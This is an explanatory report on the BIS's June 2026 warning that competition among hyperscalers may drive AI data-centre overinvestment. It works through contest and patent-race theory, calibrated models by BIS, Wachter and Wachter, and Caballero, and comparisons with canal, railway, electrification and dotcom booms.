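# The BIS warning of June 2026 that competition could drive AI overinvestment, and its comparison with past technology booms

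## What the BIS said in June 2026, and what overinvestment means

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is an international institution in Basel, Switzerland, whose members are central banks. On 28 June 2026, it warned in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that the companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) are competing so hard for the lead that they may commit more money than the technology will earn back. It compared this build-out with four earlier booms, in canals, railways, electrification and the internet, each of which ended in a recession.

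The BIS warning links the claim that spending in past booms ran ahead of returns to the claim that rivalry pushes firms to spend too much. Proving the first claim for all four booms would not show that rivalry was the cause.

The BIS has 63 member central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the German Bundesbank, according to Statement's *Is the AI Boom Heading for a Dotcom-Style Bust?*. Its job is to help them keep money and the financial system stable. It also hosts the secretariats of the Financial Stability Board and of the Basel Committee, which coordinates the Basel III rules for banks. It does not regulate technology companies. The chapter on AI advises central banks, governments and financial supervisors on policy, and does not recommend that anyone spend less on data centres.

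Pablo Hernández de Cos, the BIS's general manager, presented the report at the bank's annual general meeting in the speech *Strengthening foundations for the future* (2026). He called it the BIS's flagship publication and said it covers the challenges facing policymakers around the world. Journalists also follow it, partly because of the bank's reputation. In a passage quoted in Parekh's *AI*, the Wall Street Journal credited the BIS with a good record of predicting problems, including the 2008 financial crisis. That record is a reason to read the warning closely, but it is hardly evidence that the warning is right.

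AI is one of four "pressure points" in the report's first chapter, *Progress and peril* (2026), along with persistent inflation, growing financial vulnerabilities and weakening public finances. Over the year the chapter reviews, the world economy absorbed steep US tariffs better than forecasters had feared. The BIS attributes this partly to AI, since by some estimates AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US economic growth in 2025. Then, in early 2026, the conflict in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut the world's oil supply. The economy was therefore relying on AI spending when this second shock arrived, and the BIS worries about what would happen if that spending stopped.

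### The argument of Chapter I

The main spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and platform companies. The BIS graph of their finances covers five: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Another graph in the chapter covers seven, and one in Hernández de Cos's speech covers nine, so figures from different graphs do not always describe the same group. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure, or capex, is what they spend on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment.

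According to the BIS, the five largest will spend over a trillion dollars on AI-related capex across 2025 and 2026. It says these commitments are outpacing the companies' earnings and free cash flow, and that some of the companies are borrowing as a result. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capex, so the BIS presumably means that the spending is using up cash the companies would otherwise have kept.

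The BIS wrote that the race to spend "may be partly" the result of firms believing that only a few of them, those with the best technology, will end up with most of the market. Economists call this a winner-take-most market. A company that believes it is in one has a lot to lose by falling behind, so it has a reason to raise its budget when its rivals raise theirs. The BIS cited no evidence of what executives believe.

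The BIS warns that such intense competition "raises the risk of firms over-committing resources" to projects whose returns are still uncertain, and leaves all of the firms exposed to the same risk of poor returns. It supports this with a model of a contest between firms, in which the sector's total payoff minus its investment costs shrinks as capex rises and can turn negative in bad scenarios. If returns disappoint, lenders and investors could suddenly pull back, and the boom could become "a protracted investment bust".

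The chapter describes the scarcity of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment as another possible cause of overinvestment, besides competition. The BIS thinks firms may respond to it by signing long contracts to secure future capacity, which would commit them to the spending even if demand turned out to be weak. A firm could do this out of fear of a shortage, without trying to dominate its rivals. If data centres end up idle, it may therefore be hard to tell how much of the overinvestment came from competition.

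The BIS then compares AI investment with four earlier booms: the canal mania of the 1830s (its data are for American canals), the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification exuberance of the late 1920s and the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. Each began with a genuine technological breakthrough and drew in "capital in excess of what commercial returns could ultimately justify". The reversals in investment then caused economy-wide recessions. The BIS sees AI investment as similar in its scale and pace, which it charts against the earlier booms, and in the large productivity gains people expect from it.

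The passage covers four booms spread over 160 years in one short paragraph and does not mention competition. Press accounts shortened it further. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, and Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* both left out electrification, perhaps because few readers remember the 1920s as an electricity boom.

The BIS is not pessimistic about AI itself. It notes that studies of particular tasks often find time savings of 20 to 50%, though estimates for whole economies are more modest, at less than one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year. Hernández de Cos told the meeting in Basel that the gains are likely to arrive eventually.

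The chapter also gives a reason to doubt its comparison with past technologies. Steam, electricity and computers gave workers better tools, whereas AI might at some point improve itself and produce new ideas, so its economic effects could be quite different. BIS economists also simulated a gloomier future in which workers lose so much income to automation that too few customers remain, and growth ends up below its historical trend. Whether a trillion dollars is too much to invest depends heavily on which of these outcomes occurs, which is a separate question from how hard the hyperscalers are competing.

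### How strong the claim is

The BIS worded the warning in several ways. In the chapter, it wrote that competition raises the risk of overinvestment. *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), the media release of the same day, states that competition for market leadership "may fuel over-investment, as seen in previous innovation waves". "May fuel" is slightly stronger, but the final phrase changes the meaning more. It could mean only that earlier waves also saw too much investment, or just as easily that competition caused it, which nothing in the chapter's historical paragraph supports.

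*BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, quotes Hernández de Cos as giving the strongest version of the warning, that competition for market share may already have led to overinvestment. The word "already" does not appear in his published English speech. There he described a risk that investment in AI infrastructure "becomes excessive" because every company wants to beat the others to a dominant position.

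The rest of the Chinese quotation, about a more fragile sector and an abrupt end to the boom if AI falls short, follows the speech almost clause for clause, so a loose translation is the most likely explanation. He could also have spoken more freely to journalists. Hernández de Cos, Maechler and Smets (2026) presented the report to the press on 25 June (*BIS Media Briefing*), and the BIS's page for the event has no transcript. But Hiru News's account of his remarks to reporters also uses the conditional, saying that bottlenecks and competition "could lead to" overinvestment of the kind seen in earlier cycles.

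The BIS warned of overinvestment but did not say it had already happened. Lichtenberg noted that it stopped short of calling AI a bubble. The BIS returned to the subject in September, when Hernández de Cos gave a speech in Mumbai, *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (2026). He said AI was creating new risks to financial stability, as Reuters reported in *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026).

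Two weeks after the annual report, the BIS working paper behind the contest model made a firmer claim. *The AI investment race* (2026) estimates that AI investment is around 50% above the efficient level. The figure comes from a calibrated model rather than a count of idle data centres, and BIS working papers express their authors' views, not necessarily the bank's. Hsiao (2026), in *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns*, nevertheless reported the estimate in the present tense, writing that the race "is driving" technology giants to over-build by about half.

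### Three meanings of overinvestment

People use the word "overinvestment" for quite different things. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on a data centre that has even odds of earning $15 billion or $1 billion. The average is $8 billion, so the investment is sensible. If the data centre earns only $1 billion, the company loses $5 billion. Many people would then call this overinvestment, meaning only that returns turned out low, even though nobody made a mistake.

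Now suppose the evidence at the time supported only a one-in-ten chance of the $15 billion, but the company believed the odds were even. The average return is really $2.4 billion, so the data centre was a bad bet when the company signed for it. People who use words like "mania" and "exuberance" usually mean that forecasts were too high in this way. The eventual loss is the same $5 billion as before, so to prove excessive optimism a historian has to find out what investors expected and what they could have known.

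Competition can cause overinvestment even when every company forecasts correctly. If a market is certain to bring in $15 billion and one $6 billion data centre could serve all of it, a company that had the market to itself would make a profit of $9 billion. A second company calculates that it could take half the revenue, $7.5 billion, by building its own $6 billion data centre, so it builds one. Each company then makes a profit of $1.5 billion, for a total of $3 billion instead of $9 billion. All of the second company's revenue is taken from the first, which economists call business stealing. Although both companies made a profit, they invested $6 billion too much between them, because the first data centre could have served every customer.

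In the strict sense, overinvestment is investment above the efficient level, which is the amount that makes total payoff minus total cost as large as possible. Excessive optimism can also push firms above that level. Better forecasts would fix that problem, but they would not stop the two companies in the last example from overinvesting, because their forecasts were already perfect.

Whether investment is excessive also depends a good deal on whose payoffs are counted. The example counts only the two companies. If the second data centre had forced prices down, customers would have gained, and including them might have changed the result. The BIS uses two standards. The "net economic surplus" in the chapter's graph is the AI sector's revenue minus its capex and debt service, which leaves out anything users gain beyond the price they pay. *The AI investment race* compares investment with the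 "socially efficient level", which is based on returns to society.

In the BIS's model, rival firms overinvest because each wants one of a few dominant positions. In its account of past booms, overinvestment mostly means capital that commercial returns could not "ultimately" justify. Axios uses a weaker definition, more investment than near-term returns justify, which would include even a railway that became profitable after twenty years. In an op-ed with a co-author, Baily (2026), who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers during the late 1990s boom, granted that there was overinvestment in the dotcom years but argued that the structure of AI investment is fundamentally different. He too was applying the term to a boom whose outcome was already known.

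The working paper's summary mentions exuberance about new technologies first and the competitive race in the next sentence, so the paper evidently allows that optimism and rivalry can both drive the same boom. If both drove investment in 1845 or 1999, the collapse alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Working that out would require knowing what investors believed at the time and what they would have built without competitors.

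## Theory: how a race can push investment past the efficient level

In a mathematical model, economists can remove the competitors, leave everything else the same and compare how much firms invest, which they can't do with a historical episode such as the railway boom of the 1840s. They usually also assume that firms forecast correctly, so any overinvestment in the model comes from rivalry and not from optimism. Rivalry can push investment far above the efficient level, but the results depend heavily on the other assumptions, and in some models firms invest too little.

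### A contest for a fixed prize

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend money they cannot get back, whether they win or lose, and each can raise its chance of winning or its share of the prize by spending more. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives examples including election advertising, lawsuits, lobbying and bids to host the Olympic Games.

The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who described it as a lottery. In this version, n firms compete for a prize worth V. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a firm that buys a fifth of the tickets has a one-in-five chance.

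If total spending is X, a firm that spends x to win a prize V expects a profit of Vx/X − x. Each extra dollar raises its chance of winning by a little less than the one before. The firm stops when the last dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. If there are n identical firms, each spends x = X/n, so total spending is V(n − 1)/n.

The firms' total spending is half the value of the prize with two firms, 80% with five and 90% with ten. If the prize is $100 billion, five firms spend $16 billion each. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $20 billion on average, so its expected profit is $4 billion.

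The prize is $100 billion however much the firms spend, so the efficient level of spending is close to zero and nearly all of the $80 billion is waste. The firms would do better if they agreed to spend $1 billion each, because each would then expect a profit of $19 billion. But the agreement would be hard to keep, because if four of them kept to it, the fifth could spend $16 billion, win with a probability of 80% and expect a profit of $64 billion.

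More firms may also join. Corchón assumes that they keep joining until the contest pays no more than their best alternative. If that alternative is a safe $1 billion, there will be ten firms in the example, and together they will spend $90 billion.

The same formulas apply if the firms divide the prize in proportion to their spending, which is closer to a market where several cloud companies survive. The formulas are for identical firms. If some firms have lower costs, they spend more and win more often, so a contest can at least favour capable firms.

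A fixed prize describes lobbying for a licence reasonably well, but it describes investment in data centres poorly because they produce something that customers pay for.

### When investment enlarges the prize

*Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts* (Chung, 1996) changes Tullock's model so that the prize grows as the firms spend more. Firms could then invest too much, because each firm's investment reduces its rivals' shares of the prize, or too little, because each collects only part of the gain from enlarging it. Chung proved that under Tullock's rule for dividing the prize, and with diminishing returns to spending, the firms always invest too much in total.

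One of his examples shows how large the effect can be, though it is not the BIS's model and its figures are not estimates for AI. In the example, a sector's revenue is A√X, where X is the firms' total investment and A measures the strength of demand, so quadrupling investment only doubles revenue. With A = 20 and money in billions of dollars, investing $100 billion brings in $200 billion of revenue, and investing $400 billion brings in $400 billion.

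If we count only the firms' own revenue and costs, the efficient level of investment is the X that maximizes A√X − X. An extra dollar of investment adds A/(2√X) to the sector's revenue. This amount falls to one dollar at X = A²/4, so investment should stop there. The surplus is then 0.25A². In the dollar version, the sector invests $100 billion, receives $200 billion in revenue and keeps $100 billion.

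Now suppose five firms share the revenue in proportion to their investment and start at the efficient level, with $20 billion each. The sector earns two dollars in revenue for every dollar invested. If one firm invests another dollar, the sector's revenue rises by one dollar, so its total profit doesn't change. But the firm's own revenue rises by $1.80 because its share has grown, and 80 cents of that comes from its four rivals. If the firm doubled its investment to $40 billion while the others kept theirs the same, its profit would rise from $20 billion to $33 billion, and each rival's would fall to about $16.5 billion. The rivals have the same incentive, so they will invest more too.

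With n firms of equal size, a firm that invests one more dollar earns (A/√X)(1 − 1/(2n)) in extra revenue. Each firm stops investing when that extra revenue equals one dollar, so √X = A(1 − 1/(2n)). For five firms, √X = 0.9A and X = 0.81A², which is 3.24 times the efficient level. Revenue is 0.9A², and the surplus falls from 0.25A² to 0.09A². In dollars, the firms invest $324 billion to earn $360 billion, and keep $36 billion instead of $100 billion.

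A single firm would choose the efficient level, because it already collects all the revenue and cannot gain by taking any from a rival. With n = 1, the formula gives √X = A/2, so X = A²/4. This level is efficient only for the sector, because the calculation leaves out the customers, who may well prefer five suppliers.

The table gives the results for different numbers of firms when A = 20, in billions of dollars.

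| Firms | Total investment | Revenue | Surplus | Surplus if A halves after the firms have invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 225 | 300 | 75 | −75 |
| 5 | 324 | 360 | 36 | −144 |
| 10 | 361 | 380 | 19 | −171 |

Most of the extra investment comes from the first few rivals, so a market can have this problem with only a few competitors. Adding a second firm more than doubles total investment, while going from five firms to ten raises it by only 11%.

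The last column is closest to what worries the BIS. If demand disappoints and A falls by half after the data centres are built, a sector that invested the efficient amount earns 0.25A² and breaks even. The five racing firms earn 0.45A² on an investment of 0.81A², so they lose 0.36A², or $144 billion. Any fall in revenue of more than 10% would cause them a loss, compared with more than 50% for the efficient sector.

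The multiple of 3.24 depends heavily on the assumption that a firm's share is exactly proportional to its investment. Chung also solved the model for shares that respond less or more strongly to investment. If a firm has to invest four times as much as a rival to get twice the share, five firms together invest exactly the efficient $100 billion. If it has to invest sixteen times as much, they invest only $36 billion, because winning customers from rivals is so expensive that each firm would rather let the others pay to enlarge the market. If shares respond only slightly more than proportionally, five firms invest $400 billion and make no profit.

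*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), by Sekeris and a colleague, models players who overestimate how much their own spending affects the outcome. A little more overconfidence can make them spend more, and total spending can even exceed the value of the prize. But when they are already very overconfident relative to the number of players, more overconfidence makes them spend less, though it always attracts more entrants.

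### Business stealing, patent races and pre-emption

The square-root example takes the number of firms as given and treats all investment alike. *The AI investment race* also cites older research on why too many firms enter a market, how firms race for a discovery and when a leader will spend to keep others out.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, studied markets where a firm must pay a fixed set-up cost, such as the cost of a factory, before it can sell anything. They compared the number of firms that enter with the number that would be best for customers and firms together. Ignoring the fact that firms come in whole numbers, they found that too many enter if the firms sell the same product, keep their prices above their running costs, and sell less each time a newcomer arrives. This happens because newcomers take business from existing firms, as the second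 data centre did in the earlier example, an effect called business stealing.

In one example, seven firms enter when three would be best, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best. Part of the waste is offset because customers pay lower prices with seven firms than with three. The net loss is about 8% of the value the market could create if setting up cost nothing. If the firms act as a cartel and hold the price at the monopoly level, newcomers don't lower prices, and the loss can approach 50%. Strong price competition reduces the waste because it leaves less profit to attract later entrants.

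Too few firms may also enter when firms sell different products, because a newcomer cannot charge customers for all the benefit of the added variety. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) confirmed that business stealing leads to too many firms, but found too few when a newcomer increases its rivals' business. Economists need detailed data about a particular market to find out which case applies. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used advertising prices, station numbers and listening figures from 135 American cities to estimate how the total audience and revenue changed with the number of stations.

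*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race for an invention in which identical firms each pay for research in advance. The date of discovery depends partly on luck, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If one laboratory would need ten years on average, four working independently would need two and a half years for the first success, and five would need two. The fifth laboratory brings the discovery forward by only six months on average, but it gets a one-in-five chance of the whole prize.

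Loury found that too many firms enter a race to invent, and that each spends more than is best for all of them together because it ignores how its own progress reduces the others' chances. But the race produces the invention sooner, so whether the extra spending is wasted depends on how much an earlier discovery is worth.

Competition may also push firms towards the wrong research. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, found that competing firms put too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns and tackle the best problems too soon. In their model, research as a whole ends up worth no more than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that the firms solve. This misallocation could occur even if a sector's total spending were about right.

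A dominant company may spend early to keep a rival out of its market, which economists call pre-emption. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) proposed the idea, and *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) explains it as a kind of auction. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion, and a rival could use a newly patented technology to enter the market, after which they would earn $4 billion each. The rival would pay up to $4 billion for the patent. The monopolist would pay up to $6 billion, the profit it would lose by sharing the market, so it would outbid the rival even if it had no other use for the patent.

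The argument holds only if the highest spender is almost certain to win and the patent blocks every other way into the market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if the winner can sell the patent, entrants who are better at research than the monopolist always win the race. Gilbert describes a reply by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, who modelled discovery as uncertain. In her model, a monopolist invests less than its challenger if the invention makes the old technology obsolete, because part of what it would win is profit it already has.

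Pre-emption may reduce total investment. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts Loury's model, in which no firm can get ahead and all compete hard until the discovery, with models in which a tiny lead deters the others. A follower that knows it cannot win will not invest. Early spending by a leader therefore adds most to overinvestment when rivals still think they can catch up.

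The idea fits data centres less well than business stealing does, because owning one doesn't give a company the right to stop others from building more. But buying up scarce chips or electricity might have a similar effect.

A race can also make AI development less safe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and with more rivals it puts more into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well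 try to win.

### The case that firms invest too little

The square-root example includes only what investors earn. Customers often gain more from a new technology than they pay for it, and other firms learn from it without paying. Investors have no reason to count either benefit, so investment may be too low for society even when it is too high for the firms themselves.

There is a lot of evidence that firms invest too little in research and development (R&D). Gilbert notes that studies find a higher return to society than to the firms that pay for it. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, calculated that the best level of R&D was at least two to four times the actual level. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, the market does too little R&D, and the number of rivals doesn't affect the amount.

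Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured both business stealing and technology spillovers in the same data on American companies. They separated a company's market rivals from companies that worked on similar technology, since the two groups often differ. Research by market rivals hurt a company, as the theory of business stealing predicts, while research by companies working on similar technology helped it. This benefit was larger than the harm, and the return to society from research was at least twice the private return, so business stealing alone does not prove overinvestment.

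These estimates are for R&D, however, and capex buys buildings, chips and power equipment, so it would be a mistake to apply the multiple of two to four to data centres. Fewer of the benefits of capex are likely to reach rivals, because a chip in use by one company is unavailable to others, while any number of companies can use the same idea at once. It would also be a mistake to assume that outsiders gain nothing, since AI companies use some of the chips for research and customers may gain a great deal from cheap computing.

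The square-root example gives a rough idea of how large the outside benefits must be to justify the racing firms' investment. Suppose that for every dollar of revenue, customers and other firms gain a further s dollars that they don't pay for. The total payoff is then (1 + s)A√X, and the efficient level for society rises to (1 + s)²A²/4. Five racing firms still invest 0.81A², because s brings them no revenue. The two amounts are equal when s = 0.8, so the firms invest too much for society if outsiders gain less than 80 cents per dollar of revenue, and too little if outsiders gain more. The threshold is 50 cents for two firms and (n − 1)/n dollars for n firms.

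If outsiders gain a full dollar, for example, the efficient level for society is $400 billion. Five firms invest $324 billion, which is less than that but over three times what would be best for the firms. They would still lose $144 billion if A then halved, and anyone who had lent them money could lose some of it too. The BIS can therefore have good reason to worry about financial stability even during a boom that is good for society on balance.

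Racing causes overinvestment for society as well only if market share responds strongly to investment, new capacity mostly takes customers from rivals, and the benefits to outsiders are small. Underinvestment is more likely if spending more wins few customers, or if ideas spread quickly and users keep most of the gains. Theory alone can't settle which of these describes AI, so the BIS working paper's estimate is only as reliable as the values used in its model.

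## Calibrated models of the AI boom

Economists calibrate a model by choosing its numbers so that its results match observed data, such as how much companies invest and borrow. They can then estimate the size of an effect in dollars or percentages, while theory alone gives only its direction. But some of the numbers usually can't be found in company accounts, so economists have to choose them by judgement.

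BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated a model of the AI race in *The AI investment race*, and the annual report used a draft of the paper for its graph of the AI sector's surplus. Two other models of the boom start from different assumptions. In one, the spending is evidence that AI has become much more productive. The other, which its author did not calibrate, shows how an overpriced boom could leave the economy permanently richer. None of the three models tests whether companies are racing.

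### How the BIS model works

Firms in Rungcharoenkitkul's model compete for a few dominant positions, each of which brings a large share of AI revenue. Nobody knows how large that revenue will be, because it depends on how productive the technology turns out to be. A firm can gain a head start by committing its money early.

A firm that commits early gives up the chance to see how strong demand is before it builds. The $6 billion data centre from the first section has even odds of earning $15 billion or $1 billion, so building it now brings an average profit of $2 billion. A company with no rivals could wait until demand became clear and build only if it was strong. It would then make a profit of $9 billion half the time, or $4.5 billion on average.

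But if the first company to build keeps the whole market, waiting is worth nothing when a rival moves first, so the company builds at once and accepts the $2 billion. Because of this rivalry, a project that could not lose money now loses $5 billion half the time. The BIS model is more elaborate, but this is the basic reason a rush to commit early can make a bust more likely.

The firms fund part of their investment with debt and part through circular financing, in which a supplier takes a stake in a customer that commits to buy its chips or computing power. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a stake in an AI lab (a company that develops AI models), and the lab promises to buy $30 billion of computing power from it. The deal lets both companies expand sooner. If the lab fails, the cloud company loses its stake and the revenue it was counting on, and it may have no other customer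 for the data centres it built for the lab.

A company that can't repay its debts may have to sell equipment. AI chips have little use outside AI, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies, which will probably be short of money at the same time. *The AI investment race* cites the classic account of such "fire sales", a 1992 article by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny.

Say a company has to raise $10 billion, and its chips sell for half of what they are worth in use. It must give up chips worth $20 billion, so it loses $10 billion. If it had borrowed more and had to raise $20 billion, the larger sale might push the price down to 40% of the chips' worth. It would then give up chips worth $50 billion and lose $30 billion, three times as much for twice the debt. (A buyer who used the chips equally well would gain what the seller lost. The loss to society comes from chips that stand idle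 or go to a worse use.)

Rungcharoenkitkul also treats the stakes and debts that connect AI companies as a network. In his analysis, trouble at a single firm can spread through the sector, especially when the links are concentrated. If ten companies all depend on the same customer, for example, its failure hurts all of them, and they may then fail to pay others.

### The size of the overinvestment

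The estimate that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level comes from what Rungcharoenkitkul calls a conservative baseline. The multiple rises to about three when demand is less elastic, so that lower prices attract fewer extra purchases. Additional data centres then mostly lower the price of computing and add little to the sector's revenue. A firm that expands still gains market share, but more of its gain comes from its rivals.

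Even the baseline implies that two-thirds of the investment is efficient. Rungcharoenkitkul argues that firms are building too much computing power, but he also wrote that potential demand for AI is "clearly vast" and could justify a substantial expansion (quoted in PYMNTS, *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, 2026).

He also found that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that only a strong improvement in AI's productivity can sustain the current boom. The first result is expected in a model with fire sales, because a bigger boom leaves more debt to repay and more hardware to sell.

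The graph in the BIS annual report applies the model to total AI capex from 2025 to 2030. It plots the sector's net economic surplus for commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion, and marks the $3–4 trillion projected by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. If spending reaches that range and the multiple of 1.5 applies to all of it, the efficient level is about $2–2.7 trillion. With a multiple of three, it is about $1–1.3 trillion.

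In the first of two scenarios, "AI delivers", the companies receive all the revenue they expect. In the second, "AI disappoints", the technology is half as productive, some partnerships between hyperscalers and AI labs break up, and indebted firms have to sell assets in a hurry. The BIS says the sector's surplus could turn negative in bad scenarios like this one.

The 50% fall in productivity is an assumption, like the drop in a bank's stress test, and the graph doesn't show how likely it is. Because the bad scenario combines weak technology with financial trouble, the graph also doesn't show how much debt and circular financing would add to the losses that would occur anyway. This matters to regulators because rules on borrowing could reduce only the added losses.

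### Data, assumptions and customers

An economist can learn from company accounts and disclosed deals how much firms have invested and borrowed, and which of them own stakes in others. These sources don't show how much market share another billion dollars of data centres would win, or how many more customers would come if computing cost half as much. The size of the overinvestment depends heavily on both, as the range from 1.5 to three suggests.

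The model also assumes that firms are in a contest. In a sentence quoted by PYMNTS, Rungcharoenkitkul says his worry about the current boom applies "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions". If the hyperscalers are building mainly because customers are waiting for computing power, the model does not describe their industry.

The model is also not fully independent of the comparison with canals and railways. According to a note to the BIS graph, its calibration used evidence from historical technology booms as well as data on AI deals. Its warning of a bust is therefore based to some extent on earlier booms having ended in one. The annual report presents the model and the four earlier booms one after the other, so a reader could easily take them for two separate pieces of evidence.

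It is also unclear whether the efficient level includes customers' gains. Rungcharoenkitkul refers to social returns, which suggests that it does, but the surplus in the annual report's graph excludes those gains. The graph also subtracts the hyperscalers' payments to lenders, even though these are income for the lenders.

In the square-root example from the previous section, quadrupling investment doubled revenue, as would happen in an ordinary market if quadrupling capacity halved the price. Demand in such a market has an elasticity of 2. The table repeats the calculation for three elasticities, again with five equal firms that share revenue in proportion to their investment. The calculation assumes that every customer pays the same price and that each unit of capacity costs the same however much the firms build.

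| Elasticity of demand | Investment compared with the best level for the firms | Investment compared with the best level for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 times | 0.81 times |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 0.81 times |
| 1.5 | 4.2 times | 0.81 times |

Judged by their own profits, the firms overinvest in every case, and they do so more when demand is less elastic, as in the BIS model. But when customers' gains are also counted, the firms invest about a fifth too little. The extra capacity lowers prices, and each dollar the firms lose on computing they would have sold anyway is a dollar customers save. Prices fall faster when demand is less elastic, so customers gain the most from the extra capacity in the case where it hurts the firms most.

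These are not the BIS's calculations, and they leave out several things that could bring overinvestment back. Market share might respond more than proportionally to spending, as it may in a winner-take-most market. Companies might spend billions developing nearly identical AI models. Fire sales could destroy value for everyone. The BIS model includes at least the market-share effect and fire sales in some form, so its estimate could be right even with customers included. If the estimate leaves customers out, it shows only how much the hyperscalers are harming their own shareholders and lenders, not that society is building too many data centres.

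### Reading the spending as a forecast

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the same investment figures but assume that the hyperscalers have judged their investment correctly, so that the last dollar they invest just breaks even. They calculate that for this to be true, productivity in the AI sector must rise to about 2.7 times its previous level.

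They use a standard formula for output, Y = z^(1−α)K^α, where K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity and α is the share of income that goes to capital. A company should add capital until the last unit earns just enough to cover the return r that investors require and the rate δ at which equipment loses value:

α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

If r and δ stay the same, z/K must also stay the same. A company whose productivity rises to 2.7 times its old level will therefore want 2.7 times as much capital. Wachter and Wachter reverse this reasoning to infer the rise in productivity from the rise in investment. They don't need to know what return investors require, provided it hasn't changed.

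Investment has grown by much more than 2.7 times. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion on capex in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $1,090 billion in 2027, seven times as much. Investment rises this sharply because a company that wants more capital has to buy the additional equipment while still replacing the old. If it owns $100 billion of equipment and replaces a fifth of it every year, it normally spends $20 billion. If it suddenly wants $270 billion of equipment, it needs another $170 billion, which brings that year's spending to $190 billion, more than nine times the usual amount. Real companies can't build that quickly, and the full model spreads the surge over several years.

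The possibility of further breakthroughs adds to the incentive to invest. Wachter and Wachter assume that for two years there is a 50% chance each year of another productivity jump of the same size. Firms have to build before they know whether it will come. In the simplest version of the model, with α set at one third for illustration, this chance alone makes it worthwhile to hold about 78% more capital. If the jump doesn't come, firms would have far too much capital, data centres would sit idle and profits would fall, even though every company had calculated correctly.

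If no second jump comes, AI still adds a total of about 5 percentage points to US economic growth between 2026 and 2030. In the most extreme scenario it adds 58 points according to the paper's abstract, or about 40 according to the introduction. Wachter and Wachter contrast even the 5-point gain with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who used the tasks AI can perform to project a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Either Acemoglu's method leaves out most of what AI will do, or the hyperscalers are spending far more than they will earn back.

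Wachter and Wachter can't tell us which, because they assume that the investment is worthwhile. They call this assumption conservative because companies that expected to do better than break even would need even higher productivity. But that is true only if the companies are rational and are not investing to take revenue from each other.

Rivalry could bias their method. In the square-root example, one firm alone invests $100 billion, and five firms invest $324 billion. An economist who saw that increase without knowing about the four new rivals would conclude that demand had become 1.8 times as strong, when it had not changed. But if the five firms had been competing just as hard before the boom, rivalry would have inflated investment before and after by the same proportion, and the comparison would be sound. So the estimate of 2.7 is too high for this reason only if competition has intensified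 since 2022. That seems plausible, given that ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, but the model does not measure it.

The data also have weaknesses. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figure from contracts and other disclosures. The 2022 figure includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Excluding that spending would lower the starting point, so the productivity jump would have to be larger than 2.7.

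### A bubble that leaves something behind

Society might still benefit even if investors are wrong. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes an economy that can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. It makes little use of AI at the low level, while at the high level AI does much of the work and the economy can sustain a far larger stock of machines.

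The high state is possible because AI shifts income towards people who own capital as machines take over tasks. These people save a larger share of their income than workers do, and they accept a lower return as they get richer. Meanwhile, the return on new capital stops falling for a while because AI supplies extra labour for the other machines to work with.

Suppose, hypothetically, that new capital earns 8% a year but savers want 9%. Nobody invests more, so the economy doesn't grow. If the economy had twice as much capital, new capital might still earn 8%, but wealthier savers would accept 7%. Investment would then be worthwhile, and the economy would keep growing until returns diminished again. Reaching that point is difficult because the first investors would have to accept a lower return than they want.

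In Caballero's model, investors with accurate beliefs never move the economy to the high state, but overconfident investors might. They see good returns, assume that these will last and bid up the price of capital, which makes it profitable to build more. Eventually they see evidence that they were too optimistic, and prices fall. If they have installed enough capital by then, the economy still reaches the high state. If not, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it began.

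The price of installed capital relative to its replacement cost is the same in the low and high states and is higher only during the boom, so it has to fall whether or not the boom succeeds. A crash in technology shares would therefore not show whether the boom had failed. To find out, one would have to see whether companies kept replacing their chips afterwards, because the original machines will wear out and the lasting benefit is an economy in which buying new ones is profitable.

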